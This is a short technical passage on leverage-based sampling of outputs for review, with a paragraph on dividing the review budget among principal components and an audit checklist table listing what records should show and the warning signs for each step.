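The team can report how much of the budget went to each principal component by dividing each review among the components in proportion to t_ij²/(s_j + λ), the terms that sum to the output's ridge leverage. In the pool with strange answers, this would show which components received most of the reviews.

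| Check | What the records should show | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | A hash and a date earlier than the draw | Outputs added or removed afterwards |
| Draw | One draw, with a seed created after the freeze | A default seed, or several draws |
| Selection probabilities | A positive probability for every output in the pool, including those not selected | Probabilities only for the reviewed outputs, or some equal to zero |
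| Weights | A stated uniform share, and no weight above n/(αm) | A few labels that dominate the fit |
| Missing labels | Skipped outputs, with reasons | A skip rate that rises with leverage |
| Selected and random samples | Weighted and plain estimates that agree within sampling error | A gap of more than about two standard errors |
| Budget per direction | Reviews per direction, with examples of the outputs | Many reviews on garbled or templated text |
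| Evaluation | A random sample that played no part in fitting, with its size fixed in advance | An error rate calculated from the training labels |
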